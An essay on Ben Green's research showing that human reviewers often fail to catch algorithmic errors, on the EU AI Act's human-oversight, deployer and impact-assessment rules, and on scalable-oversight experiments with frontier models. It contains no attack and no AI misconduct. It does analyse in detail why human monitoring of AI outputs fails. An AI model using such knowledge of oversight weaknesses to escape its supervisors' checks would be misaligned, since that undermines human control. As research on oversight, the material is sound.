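# Ben Green's critiques of human oversight and tech ethics, and their bearing on AI safety and frontier-model governance

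## Green's arguments about human oversight and tech ethics, 2019 to 2022

Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, trained as an applied mathematician and earned his doctorate at Harvard, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Ben Green* page. He is not the number theorist of the same name. Between 2019 and 2022 he argued that people cannot reliably catch the mistakes of the algorithms they oversee, so laws requiring them to do so make faulty systems look respectable. In the same period he argued that technology companies use the language of ethics to look responsible without changing what they do.

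Green was writing about courts, welfare offices, police departments and the technology industry before any law dealt with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. He suspected that human oversight might not provide any real check and that a company's promises might not bind it. Both suspicions now bear on disputes over the EU AI Act, the supervision of frontier models and the safety policies of AI companies.

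The typical algorithm in Green's work is a risk assessment, a statistical model that estimates the chance of a bad outcome. For instance, it might estimate the chance that a defendant released before trial will miss court or be arrested again, and a judge would see that estimate before deciding whether to release the defendant. Governments like these tools for their promised accuracy and consistency. Critics point to their errors, their racial biases, and the rigidity of applying a fixed rule to an individual life. Leaving the final decision to a person seems like a way to get the benefits without the dangers. Green calls this human oversight, by which he means only a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm gives a particular prediction or decision. The term covers a judge deciding whether to follow a risk score, but not a public task force deciding whether the court should have the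 software at all.

### The experiments with Yiling Chen

Green's doubts began with experiments that he and Yiling Chen of Harvard ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For the first, Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built a risk assessment from the records of 47,141 felony defendants whom American courts had released before trial. It was about as accurate as the tools that courts use. They then gave 554 people short profiles of 25 defendants each and asked how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again. Some participants saw only the profile; others also saw the algorithm's estimate. The researchers knew what each defendant had gone on to do, so they could score every answer:

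score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant violated the terms of release and 0 if not. A prediction of 0% or 100% scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and a prediction of 50% always scores 0.75.

People working alone scored an average of 0.756, barely better than answering 50% every time. People who saw the algorithm's estimate averaged 0.786, and the algorithm by itself averaged 0.807. The advice improved people's accuracy, but they would have done better still by copying it, because their changes tended to make the estimates worse. Over their 25 cases, 23.7% of the advised participants beat the algorithm and 64.1% fell short of it. They were also poor judges of their own performance and the algorithm's. The more confident they were, the lower they scored, and their ratings of the algorithm were unrelated to its accuracy on the cases they saw.

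Participants also responded to the algorithm's advice differently depending on the defendant's race. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than what people guessed unaided, its upward influence on their answers was 25.9% stronger for black defendants than for white ones. Participants estimated a higher risk than the algorithm did in 30.0% of cases with black defendants and 22.0% of cases with white defendants. Green and Chen call these "disparate interactions". Part of the cause was that participants added risk for prior arrests and convictions, which the algorithm had already taken into account, and black defendants in the data had more of both.

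Later that year, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested whether a better way of presenting the advice would fix this. They had 1,156 people predict pretrial outcomes and 732 predict loan defaults. Some saw no advice and some saw the bare number. For others, the researchers filled in the algorithm's answer in advance, added an explanation, revealed the true outcome after each case, or asked for a prediction before showing the advice. Asking for a prediction first worked best. In the pretrial setting, it gave an average score of 0.782, compared with 0.774 for the bare number, 0.750 for no advice and 0.803 for the algorithm alone. The racial gap in how far the algorithm pulled people's predictions upward was also 81.5% smaller than with the bare number. Explanations did not improve on the bare number. Revealing outcomes backfired, because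 people who had just seen a yes or a no began to guess 0% or 100%.

None of the five ways of presenting the algorithm's advice enabled participants to judge its accuracy or their own. Only one combination of presentation and setting, explanations for loan decisions, led participants to rely more on the algorithm when it was more accurate. In the pretrial setting, participants given explanations relied on it less when it was more accurate.

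Judges must both predict a defendant's risk and weigh it against the defendant's liberty. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked whether seeing a risk score changes that weighing. Asking people to estimate risk makes them think about it, so Green and Chen had separate groups estimate risk and make decisions. Of 2,140 participants, about a quarter estimated risk, and the rest decided whether to detain a defendant or whether to refuse a government home-improvement loan. Half of each group saw the algorithm's advice. Green and Chen then used the first group's average estimates as a proxy for the risk that the second group perceived.

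The algorithm's advice made risk estimates more accurate in both settings, but it also changed how people acted on a given level of risk. When participants perceived a loan applicant's risk as 30%, they refused the loan 8.7% of the time without the algorithm and 18.8% of the time with it. In the pretrial setting, the algorithm made participants more sensitive to differences in risk, so they detained fewer low-risk people and more high-risk people. They did not seem to notice the change, and those who had seen the algorithm expressed less support for basing decisions on risk.

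The study's headline figures, a 1.9% increase in the racial disparity in detention and an 8.3% reduction in government lending, are in percentage points and come from simulations. The simulations compare participants' decisions with those they would have made if the algorithm had improved their risk estimates without changing how they weighed risk. Under that assumption, they would have refused 14.9% of loans. They refused 23.2% with the change in weighing and 22.2% with no algorithm, so the algorithm left lending roughly unchanged and the expected benefit of better prediction disappeared. In the pretrial setting, the change in weighing lowered detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for black defendants, which widened the gap.

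These participants were all laypeople who worked for about twenty minutes. Green and Chen reply that judges show many of the same biases, and that earlier experiments like these matched how researchers have seen judges behave. That is a reason to take the results seriously, but evidence from real courts and police forces should count for more.

### What the laws ask for, and the evidence against it

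Such evidence makes up a large part of *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022). Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial risk assessments in American criminal justice and child welfare. He then sorted them by what the human is supposed to do.

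Twenty documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. They follow the model of Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions when the effects are serious. Fourteen documents stress discretion, meaning that the official must be free to overrule the algorithm. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines the word precisely, but together they suggest a reviewer who has the authority and competence to disagree, understands how the algorithm works, and considers all the evidence instead of relying on the score.

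Green first argues that research supports none of these approaches. Rules against "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to dismiss, since an agency can avoid them by adding a person who rubber-stamps the output. In courts and child welfare, a person usually makes the final decision already, so the rules do not apply to the cases that worry people most. Some of these laws let people demand human review afterwards, but that leaves it to those already harmed by a decision to seek the review.

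Automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and check its output too little, undermines human discretion. A person may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or may follow its advice despite contrary evidence. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct at three times the true rate. American judges in several jurisdictions have erred in the other direction, often overruling recommendations to release defendants and often treating black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green cites one study that counts against his argument, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors, but he thinks the rest of the literature outweighs it.

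As for "meaningful" oversight, most officials in high-stakes settings can already override the algorithm, and they tend to do it badly. Helping them understand the algorithm may not improve their oversight either. Green points to experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even incorrect ones, and to another in which seeing a model's workings made people worse at spotting its mistakes. Automation bias also persists despite training and explicit instructions to check.

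A conscientious reviewer can make decisions less accurate. Suppose an algorithm decides 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases correctly. The reviewer corrects 30 of its 100 errors but overturns 60 of its correct decisions. That leaves 900 + 30 − 60 = 870 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%.

For review to raise accuracy, more than half of the overrides must be right. Here 30 of 90 are. In general, if the algorithm is right a share *a* of the time, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *w* of its correct answers, review helps only when

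(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*

If an algorithm is 90% accurate, a reviewer improves on it only if *c*, the share of its errors they correct, is more than nine times *w*, the share of its correct answers they spoil. In 1,000 cases, a reviewer who corrects 30 of the 100 errors must spoil fewer than 30 of the 900 correct answers. At 99% accuracy, *c* must be more than 99 times *w*, so a more accurate algorithm leaves a reviewer less room to improve the results.

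Accuracy may be the wrong measure. If the errors the reviewer catches are on average more than twice as harmful as the ones she introduces, the review is worth having even at 87% accuracy. She might also have managed only 80% on her own, in which case the algorithm made her more accurate even though her review made its results less accurate, as happened in the 2019 experiments.

### False security and misplaced blame

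The second flaw is that, if human oversight does so little, a law that relies on it can be worse than no law, because it lets an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise have defended. Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges could use COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts re-arrest, in sentencing. The court was worried about the tool's errors and biases, and about due process, but it allowed COMPAS on condition that judges used their discretion and received a list of warnings with the score. It upheld Loomis's own sentence because the lower court "would have imposed the same sentence regardless" of the score.

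Green thinks this reasoning is self-defeating. COMPAS can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so if it may inform only sentences that a judge would have reached without it, there is no reason to show it to the judge. Telling judges to be careful also does not make the score more accurate or the process fairer.

People seem unable to use a score only as a prompt for a second look, as a defender of the court might suggest. The participants in the 2021 experiment gave risk more weight without realising it, and a judge who does the same cannot correct for it.

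This flaw also affects who is blamed when a system fails. In 2020 it emerged that Detroit police had arrested the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The same chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But the department's leaders chose the tool and the vendors sold it, and having a human in the loop let both take credit for the technology while the officers were punished. He adds that this would remain a problem even if oversight worked.

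### Institutional oversight

Green wants to move the main check on algorithms to an earlier point, when an agency decides whether to adopt one. Under what he calls institutional oversight, the agency must first present evidence that justifies using the algorithm and win public approval. He does not want to ban all algorithms or let them run without human involvement.

Green would ban applications that would be unjust however accurate they became, such as facial recognition and predictive policing. For every other use, the agency would ask how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. To count as trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed rigorous tests for the task at hand and be open to inspection, with a higher standard for higher-stakes decisions.

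| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide; the algorithm has a part only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People alone decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or nearly so | People decide; the algorithm has a part only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

Although Green criticizes algorithms, he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse in the bottom-left cell, where a decision follows a clear rule and the algorithm is good.

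Green wants an agency to test people and an algorithm together before having them work together, since testing the algorithm alone reveals little about how the pair will perform. The agency would first run experiments with laypeople, which are quick and harm nobody, and then test practitioners in a laboratory. It could adopt the algorithm only if the algorithm improved people's decisions and they proved able to supervise it. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities. Green found that no existing policy required such a test before adoption, including the 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act, which lawmakers later amended.

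The last step would be public approval. A city could copy Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 departments have needed the city council's consent before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could extend the notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and must answer them.

Green's position has two weaknesses. First, the default in the mixed cells of the table is to let people decide alone, yet unaided people had the lowest accuracy in both of the 2019 experiments. Green would presumably answer that accuracy is only part of a good decision, and the 2021 experiment gives him some support. Second, he asks for rigorous evidence that front-line staff can oversee an algorithm but offers little evidence that a city council can. He concedes that involving the public properly remains an open challenge.

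### How far oversight could improve

Green calls this an open empirical question, and he expects some progress. Experiments, including his own, have already shown that it helps to have people commit to an answer before they see the algorithm's. He also wants research on training, and on requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides. But he doubts that any of this will be enough, for three reasons.

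The first is that the job is harder than the one it replaces. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people, and then ask the same people to find the mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge had described this as one of the "ironies of automation" in 1983. (Researchers on scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, start from much the same difficulty.)

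Green also argues that oversight policies have no clear goal against which to measure success. Governments want algorithms for their consistency and people for their flexibility. A policy that requires both, without specifying which takes priority when they conflict, gives reviewers no basis for deciding when to override the algorithm. He again uses *Loomis* as his example.

His last reason would still apply however much the technology improved. Even if reviewers followed every accurate judgment and caught every error, they would still be helping to run the system. If it expands surveillance or entrenches inequality, their good work makes it harder for critics to argue that it should not exist. A reader who thinks police facial recognition is acceptable once it is accurate will not be persuaded. The experiments cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about what governments ought to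 do.

### Tech ethics

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published guidelines on trustworthy AI that listed human agency and oversight as the first requirement and contained no red lines. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, had worked on red lines and said industry representatives weakened them. Only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. For Green, the episode shows how faith in human oversight can keep people from asking whether to use a system at all. It also illustrates his 2021 argument about "tech ethics", the principles, boards, courses and toolkits that multiplied after a series of scandals in the technology industry.

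Green first objects that tech ethics principles require little. Almost anyone can endorse fairness or respect, because such abstract words do not tell an engineer what to do. The bodies meant to uphold these principles also have little power. Ethics boards at companies such as Google and Axon, a maker of police equipment, could not veto a project, and professional computing associations have no serious way to punish members who break their codes.

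Tech ethics also concentrates on individual engineers and product design. Checklists and fairness toolkits help people build a system better, but they rarely address whether to build it or who should decide. Engineers seldom control company strategy, and executives can keep a controversial project secret from most of them. Designers also can't prevent harms that come from a business model, such as mass data collection.

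People who work on ethics inside a technology firm also feel pressure to show that their work serves the business, and they meet resistance when it does not. Microsoft published principles for AI and made commitments on facial recognition, then invested in AnyVision, an Israeli facial-recognition company that supported military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. Google fired Timnit Gebru and later Margaret Mitchell, the two leaders of its ethical AI team, after it objected to a paper they had co-written on the harms of large language models.

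Critics call the result ethics-washing, which means using the language or institutions of ethics to improve a reputation or prevent regulation without changing conduct. Green sees a precedent in the 1970s Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the dangers of genetic engineering. The organisers kept biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda and treated the remaining issues as a technical problem, which helped the scientists keep regulating themselves.

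Green's evidence on tech ethics is weaker than his evidence on human oversight. He relies on telling cases and historical parallels, and does not try to count how often an ethics team has stopped or changed a product. When Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student at MIT, made a similar attack in 2019, some people in the field objected that he had overlooked the reforms they had won. Green acknowledges that people inside companies are pursuing a more ambitious version of tech ethics, but he predicts that the companies' narrower version will absorb it because the companies have the money and influence.

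Green proposes to judge tech ethics by who gets to define it and what it does in practice, just as scholars of technology judge a machine by how people make it and what happens when they use it. For a company's ethics board, that means finding out who chose the members, whether they can stop a product, and whether they ever have. He does not conclude that anyone should give up on ethics.

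## The EU AI Act's human-oversight rule, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and Green included the proposal among his 41 policies. The Commission called human oversight, along with other safeguards, "strictly necessary to mitigate the risks to fundamental rights and safety". Green grouped the proposal with policies that call for "meaningful" oversight, because the Commission wanted more than a token human presence and worried that people would rely too much on the machine.

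Green gave the Commission credit for requiring risky systems to be assessed in advance, which is close to his own demand for trustworthy algorithms. But he thought its list of bans was too short. A coalition of 62 civil-society organisations had asked for prohibitions in five areas: biometric mass surveillance, border and migration control, social scoring, predictive policing, and risk assessment in criminal justice. The Commission proposed to ban some uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and classed most of the others as "high-risk", which made them lawful under conditions that included human oversight. The proposal did not require a test of whether people could oversee the systems, or public approval, both of which Green's institutional oversight would add.

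The EU adopted the Act in June 2024 and kept the high-risk category. A system can be high-risk because its use is on a list that includes education, asylum and criminal proceedings, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), a legal analysis, cites a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

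### What providers must build

The first set of duties falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who do the overseeing must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults
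- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar

Most of this repeats the "meaningful" oversight formula that Green criticised, and his objections still apply. The Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) records that under the draft, overseers should "fully understand" the system. The final wording is "properly understand", which is easier to achieve, but in the experiments Green cites, seeing how a model worked did not help people catch its mistakes.

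A caseworker who distrusts one score can ignore it, but the stop button is useful because halting the system also protects the next applicant.

Article 14 also treats oversight as a backstop, needed especially where risks remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A provider therefore cannot lawfully substitute a human reviewer for a decent algorithm. This partly answers Green's complaint about *Loomis*, where the court doubted the tool but relied on the judge's discretion to compensate.

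As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. The legislative history barely explains why. An earlier European Parliament opinion referred to experiments on automation bias, but the final recitals do not.

Laux and Ruschemeier think the choice is one-sided, because people also reject good advice from algorithms. A provider that wants to be sure of complying with Article 14 might design its system to make overseers doubt the output. The needless corrections would then harm the deployer and the people whose cases the overseers decide. Green's evidence that American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants suggests that this is a real danger. Laux and Ruschemeier still see a rationale for the rule, since lawmakers may have decided that they would rather tolerate human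 error than let machines take over decisions.

Article 14 has one stricter rule, for systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. How much this helps depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept a false match only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If both tend to be misled by the same resemblances, the figure could be close to the 30% for a single checker. London police officers have put too much faith in facial-recognition matches, and this looks more like a shared tendency than unrelated mistakes.

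EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check where it matters most, for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, if they consider the requirement disproportionate. Both of Green's facial-recognition examples, London and Detroit, involve the police.

### What deployers must do

*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for putting little emphasis on the responsibilities of human overseers. The adopted Act is more specific about who the overseers should be. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers (organisations that use a high-risk system, such as hospitals, banks or welfare offices) must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it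 endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the regulator. For the listed uses, they must tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

Article 26 is the Act's best answer to Green's worry about misplaced blame. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief and the vendors could blame a sloppy investigation. Under the Act, a regulator could ask the department whether it had trained its officers and given them enough support to question a match. The duty belongs to the organisation, so its leaders cannot meet it by disciplining a detective.

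But the Act does not define competence, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act explicitly requires the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions, to make overseers aware of automation bias, while many causes of that bias, such as workload, tiredness and poor training, depend on the deployer. They argue that courts should read the two articles together so that deployers share the duty, but the Act does not state that deployers have it.

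Under Article 26, police who use facial recognition to search recorded footage for a suspect generally need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest. This is a real outside check, though it covers one search at a time and can come after the search. The article also forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on" the system's output, which is the weakest formula in Green's survey. That would rule out an arrest based on a match alone, but a department might comply by having a detective look at the match briefly.

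The EU's Court of Justice has since made this loophole harder to use in data-protection law. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, it ruled that if a lender relies decisively on an automated score, the score itself can count as a "solely" automated decision under the GDPR, even though a person at the lender has the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The ruling weakens Green's claim that, under the letter of the law, any nominal human involvement is enough to escape such rules. It doesn't affect his evidence that people with real discretion often use it badly.

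### The impact assessment

The fundamental rights impact assessment is the part of the Act that looks most like institutional oversight. Before first using a high-risk system from the Act's list of sensitive uses, some deployers must write down how they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm it could do and what they will do if the harm occurs. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of AI for certain financial uses. The Commission's *Recital 96* page lists banks and insurers as examples of the last group. Most private employers are not covered, even if they use AI to choose whom to hire, and systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

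Article 27 requires deployers to write an assessment before they use an algorithm, as Green wanted. On oversight, however, the assessment only has to include "a description of the implementation of human oversight measures", not evidence that the measures work. Deployers must notify the regulator of the results, but Article 27 doesn't require them to wait for its approval or consult the public. In similar cases, they may reuse an earlier assessment or one by the provider.

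An example from Green's paper shows how little this could change. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers should get. The service praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when people objected, it called the score a mere "second opinion" that a human would review. A similar agency could put that statement in its impact assessment as its description of human oversight. Green would want to know how often caseworkers changed the score and whether their changes improved it.

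The Act also sorts systems by how much harm they could do, but not by how much discretion a decision needs, which Green also considers. It has moved slightly towards his position on bans. The 2026 amendment prohibited AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It did not add bans on the police and border uses that the civil-society coalition was concerned about.

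### Whether anyone must show that oversight works

How much Article 14 requires depends largely on the word "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier argue that requiring effective oversight is meaningless unless someone checks whether the measures achieve anything. They therefore reject the reading that providers could meet their duty about automation bias with a notice, like the list of warnings that the Wisconsin court required with each COMPAS score. On their interpretation, the Act already contains a weak version of the test that Green found missing.

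A requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias would be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision does not prove bias, since a careful person can also be wrong. Psychologists usually detect the bias by comparing many decisions in an experiment, and recreating someone's work as an experiment after a complaint would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions that overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions. Approving each case within a few seconds would suggest that a reviewer had relied too heavily on the system.

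Often there is also no agreed right answer to judge the overseer against. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from the psychologist Markus Langer and his colleagues. The provider of a hiring tool promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer might reasonably let the result stand, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage. It would be very difficult to prove that she had deferred to the machine. Green's complaint that oversight laws have no clear measure of success applies to this case.

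Laux and Ruschemeier would put the missing detail into harmonised standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to show that they comply. They want these standards to require providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than deference. Their "gold standard" is to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect lawmakers to find this too expensive and suggest a checklist as a fallback. Such testing is close to what Green proposed, though they cite him only once, for the general observation that people and technology interact in unexpected ways.

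They also describe how a provider can avoid Article 14 entirely. A system on the list of sensitive uses escapes the high-risk category if the provider judges that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. No authority reviews this judgment beforehand. Yet automation bias gives reason to doubt that a system meant only to support a decision will stay in that role. Here, a person's involvement can exempt a system from the rules on human oversight, a loophole very like the one Green found in laws on "solely" automated decisions.

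### Humanwashing, and the case for better design

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, draw on Green directly and at length. They define humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, as the use of phrases like "human in the loop" to make a system look good without disclosing its possible downsides. They extend Green's critique from governments to companies, commentators and academics.

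They trace the phrase "in the loop" to control engineering, where it had a precise meaning. A robot's sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back, and a human operator can be part of that circuit. A system that scores loan applications has no such circuit. Calling its reviewer "in the loop" leaves out important details, such as what she sees, when she can step in and whether stepping in makes any difference.

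They think the legal meaning of Article 14 is still unclear, and they point to places where European law has rewarded a nominal human role. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a part. That gave companies a reason to say that a human was involved without giving details.

They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than a hundred studies as evidence about performance. In those studies, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and when the AI was better than the person, and the latter fits the arithmetic of review. The pair may still do better than the person alone, as in Green and Chen's 2019 experiments.

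The humanwashing charge is more persuasive as a criticism of marketing than of Article 14, which does not use the word "loop" and is fairly specific about what overseers must be able to do. Wilson and colleagues also do not count how often companies make such empty claims. They propose surveys and workplace observation to find out what the people "in the loop" actually do.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), including Laux, are more hopeful in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which they wrote partly in response to Article 14. They accept much of the criticism of human oversight, citing Green for the point that it may sometimes be beyond human ability, and Green and Chen for the point that it can introduce errors and biases of its own. They conclude that organisations have to design oversight deliberately and judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

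Their main idea is to divide the work among several people. In a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist would correct errors in individual patients' reports. A senior radiologist would audit decisions, and a safety officer would watch for a decline in the system's accuracy over time. A compliance officer could order the developers to retrain the system. Only the first job is human oversight in Green's sense. The others could catch patterns that nobody would notice one scan at a time, such as worse results for one group of patients.

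This is a better plan than a lone reviewer with a warning label, and Green also calls for monitoring after adoption. But Gaube and colleagues present a framework, a template for documenting it and a list of open problems. They have not yet shown that hospitals or welfare offices that follow the framework will do better. All of these layers also operate on a system already in use, whereas Green would first ask whether the organisation should have adopted it.

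### The delay, and what the rule leaves out

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU says it delayed the duties because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their regulators. A grace period also covers any model of high-risk system already on the market when the rules start, as long as its design does not change.

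The amendment left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but loosened some related rules. For regulated products, the Commission may now limit the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where other EU safety law gives equal protection. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now need only "support the development" of that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The separate duty to choose competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems remains. The delay leaves time to write better standards that settle how much proof "effectively" requires.

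Even when the duties start, they will cover only high-risk systems. The opening article in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier models, have separate rules. A frontier model comes under Article 14 only as part of a high-risk system. If a company uses one to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the tool will normally be high-risk, and the employer will need a competent person to oversee it. Green's evidence about judges and caseworkers is directly relevant to that kind of oversight. Article 14 does not require anyone to check what the same model does when a programmer uses it to write ordinary software.

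## Whether people can oversee frontier models, 2022 to 2026

When developers train a frontier model, they have people rate its answers and then adjust it to produce more answers like the ones rated highly. This works only if the raters can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good. Scalable oversight is the attempt to keep this supervision reliable when the model is better at the task than the people judging it.

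*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reported an early experiment by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic. They started from the mismatch Green took from Bainbridge, in which the overseer is less able than the system, but treated it as a problem that research might solve.

It is hard to test whether oversight works when nobody knows the right answer. Bowman and colleagues used "sandwiching", a design that the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts, or an answer key, check the results only at the end. A method that works here might also work on a model that no expert can match.

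In the experiment, one group answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions with a chatbot's help and another 100 without it. A second group did the same with questions about stories of about 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the whole story.

| Share of correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
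| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

In Green and Chen's experiments, people who saw the algorithm's advice still did worse than the algorithm. Here they outscored the model by about ten points. But the experiment was small, with ten participants, and its design favored them. The researchers left out the best unaided performer in each of the two groups, since both had outscored the model. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which no supervisor of a superhuman model could count on. Participants' confidence also rose more than their accuracy. When the group's combined answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

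### Deferring to the model

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts and found a less favorable explanation for part of the result. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot than people who answered incorrectly, and those who sent it no messages did best. This suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest.

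An example shows how well that strategy can work. Suppose a woman knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives her an expected score of 55%. The model scores 65%, both overall and on the questions she doesn't know. If she copies its answers to those questions, the pair scores 40 + (0.65 × 60) = 79%. That beats both the model's score and her own, though she hasn't caught any of the model's mistakes on questions she couldn't already answer. She would add nothing if the model also answered correctly every question she knows.

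The results on the story questions are harder to explain away. Nobody had time to read the story, so few participants could have known the answers in advance, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on these questions. Participants reported asking the chatbot for quotations and then looking for them in the text, which is real checking but requires a text to check against.

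Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that when an AI was better at a task than a person, adding the person usually made the results worse. Recchia and colleagues point out that the combination did better than either alone when the human was the stronger of the two, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect in either direction. As models improve, they outperform people on more tasks, so adding a person tends to lower accuracy on more of them.

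Recchia and colleagues also ran their own test with 106 freelancers in Britain. Each answered up to 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

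The suggestions did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, so neither group beat the model. The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Many took finding no contradiction as confirmation. One misled participant wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI was correct.

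This result reflects poorly on safeguards that only tell people to check, but it is weaker evidence against scalable oversight as a whole. GPT-4 was old by the time the study appeared, the participants were laypeople, and experts judged only 39% of the suggested lines of research likely to help with the questions GPT-4 had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues accept that better methods could improve the results.

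### A fact-checker with an AI assistant

Google DeepMind had some success with one such method. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They built an AI fact-checker that could either rate a sentence itself or help a person rate it. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The fact-checker splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
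2. It searches the web and selects quotations that bear on each claim.
3. It explains what the evidence shows and rates the claims and the sentence.
4. It does all this 50 times. The most common rating becomes its answer, and the share of valid runs that agree becomes its confidence.
5. If its confidence is above 62%, its answer stands. Otherwise people rate the sentence, with or without the fact-checker's help.

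Over the whole set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. A majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time, still less often than the AI. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, it was right only 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Handing just those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

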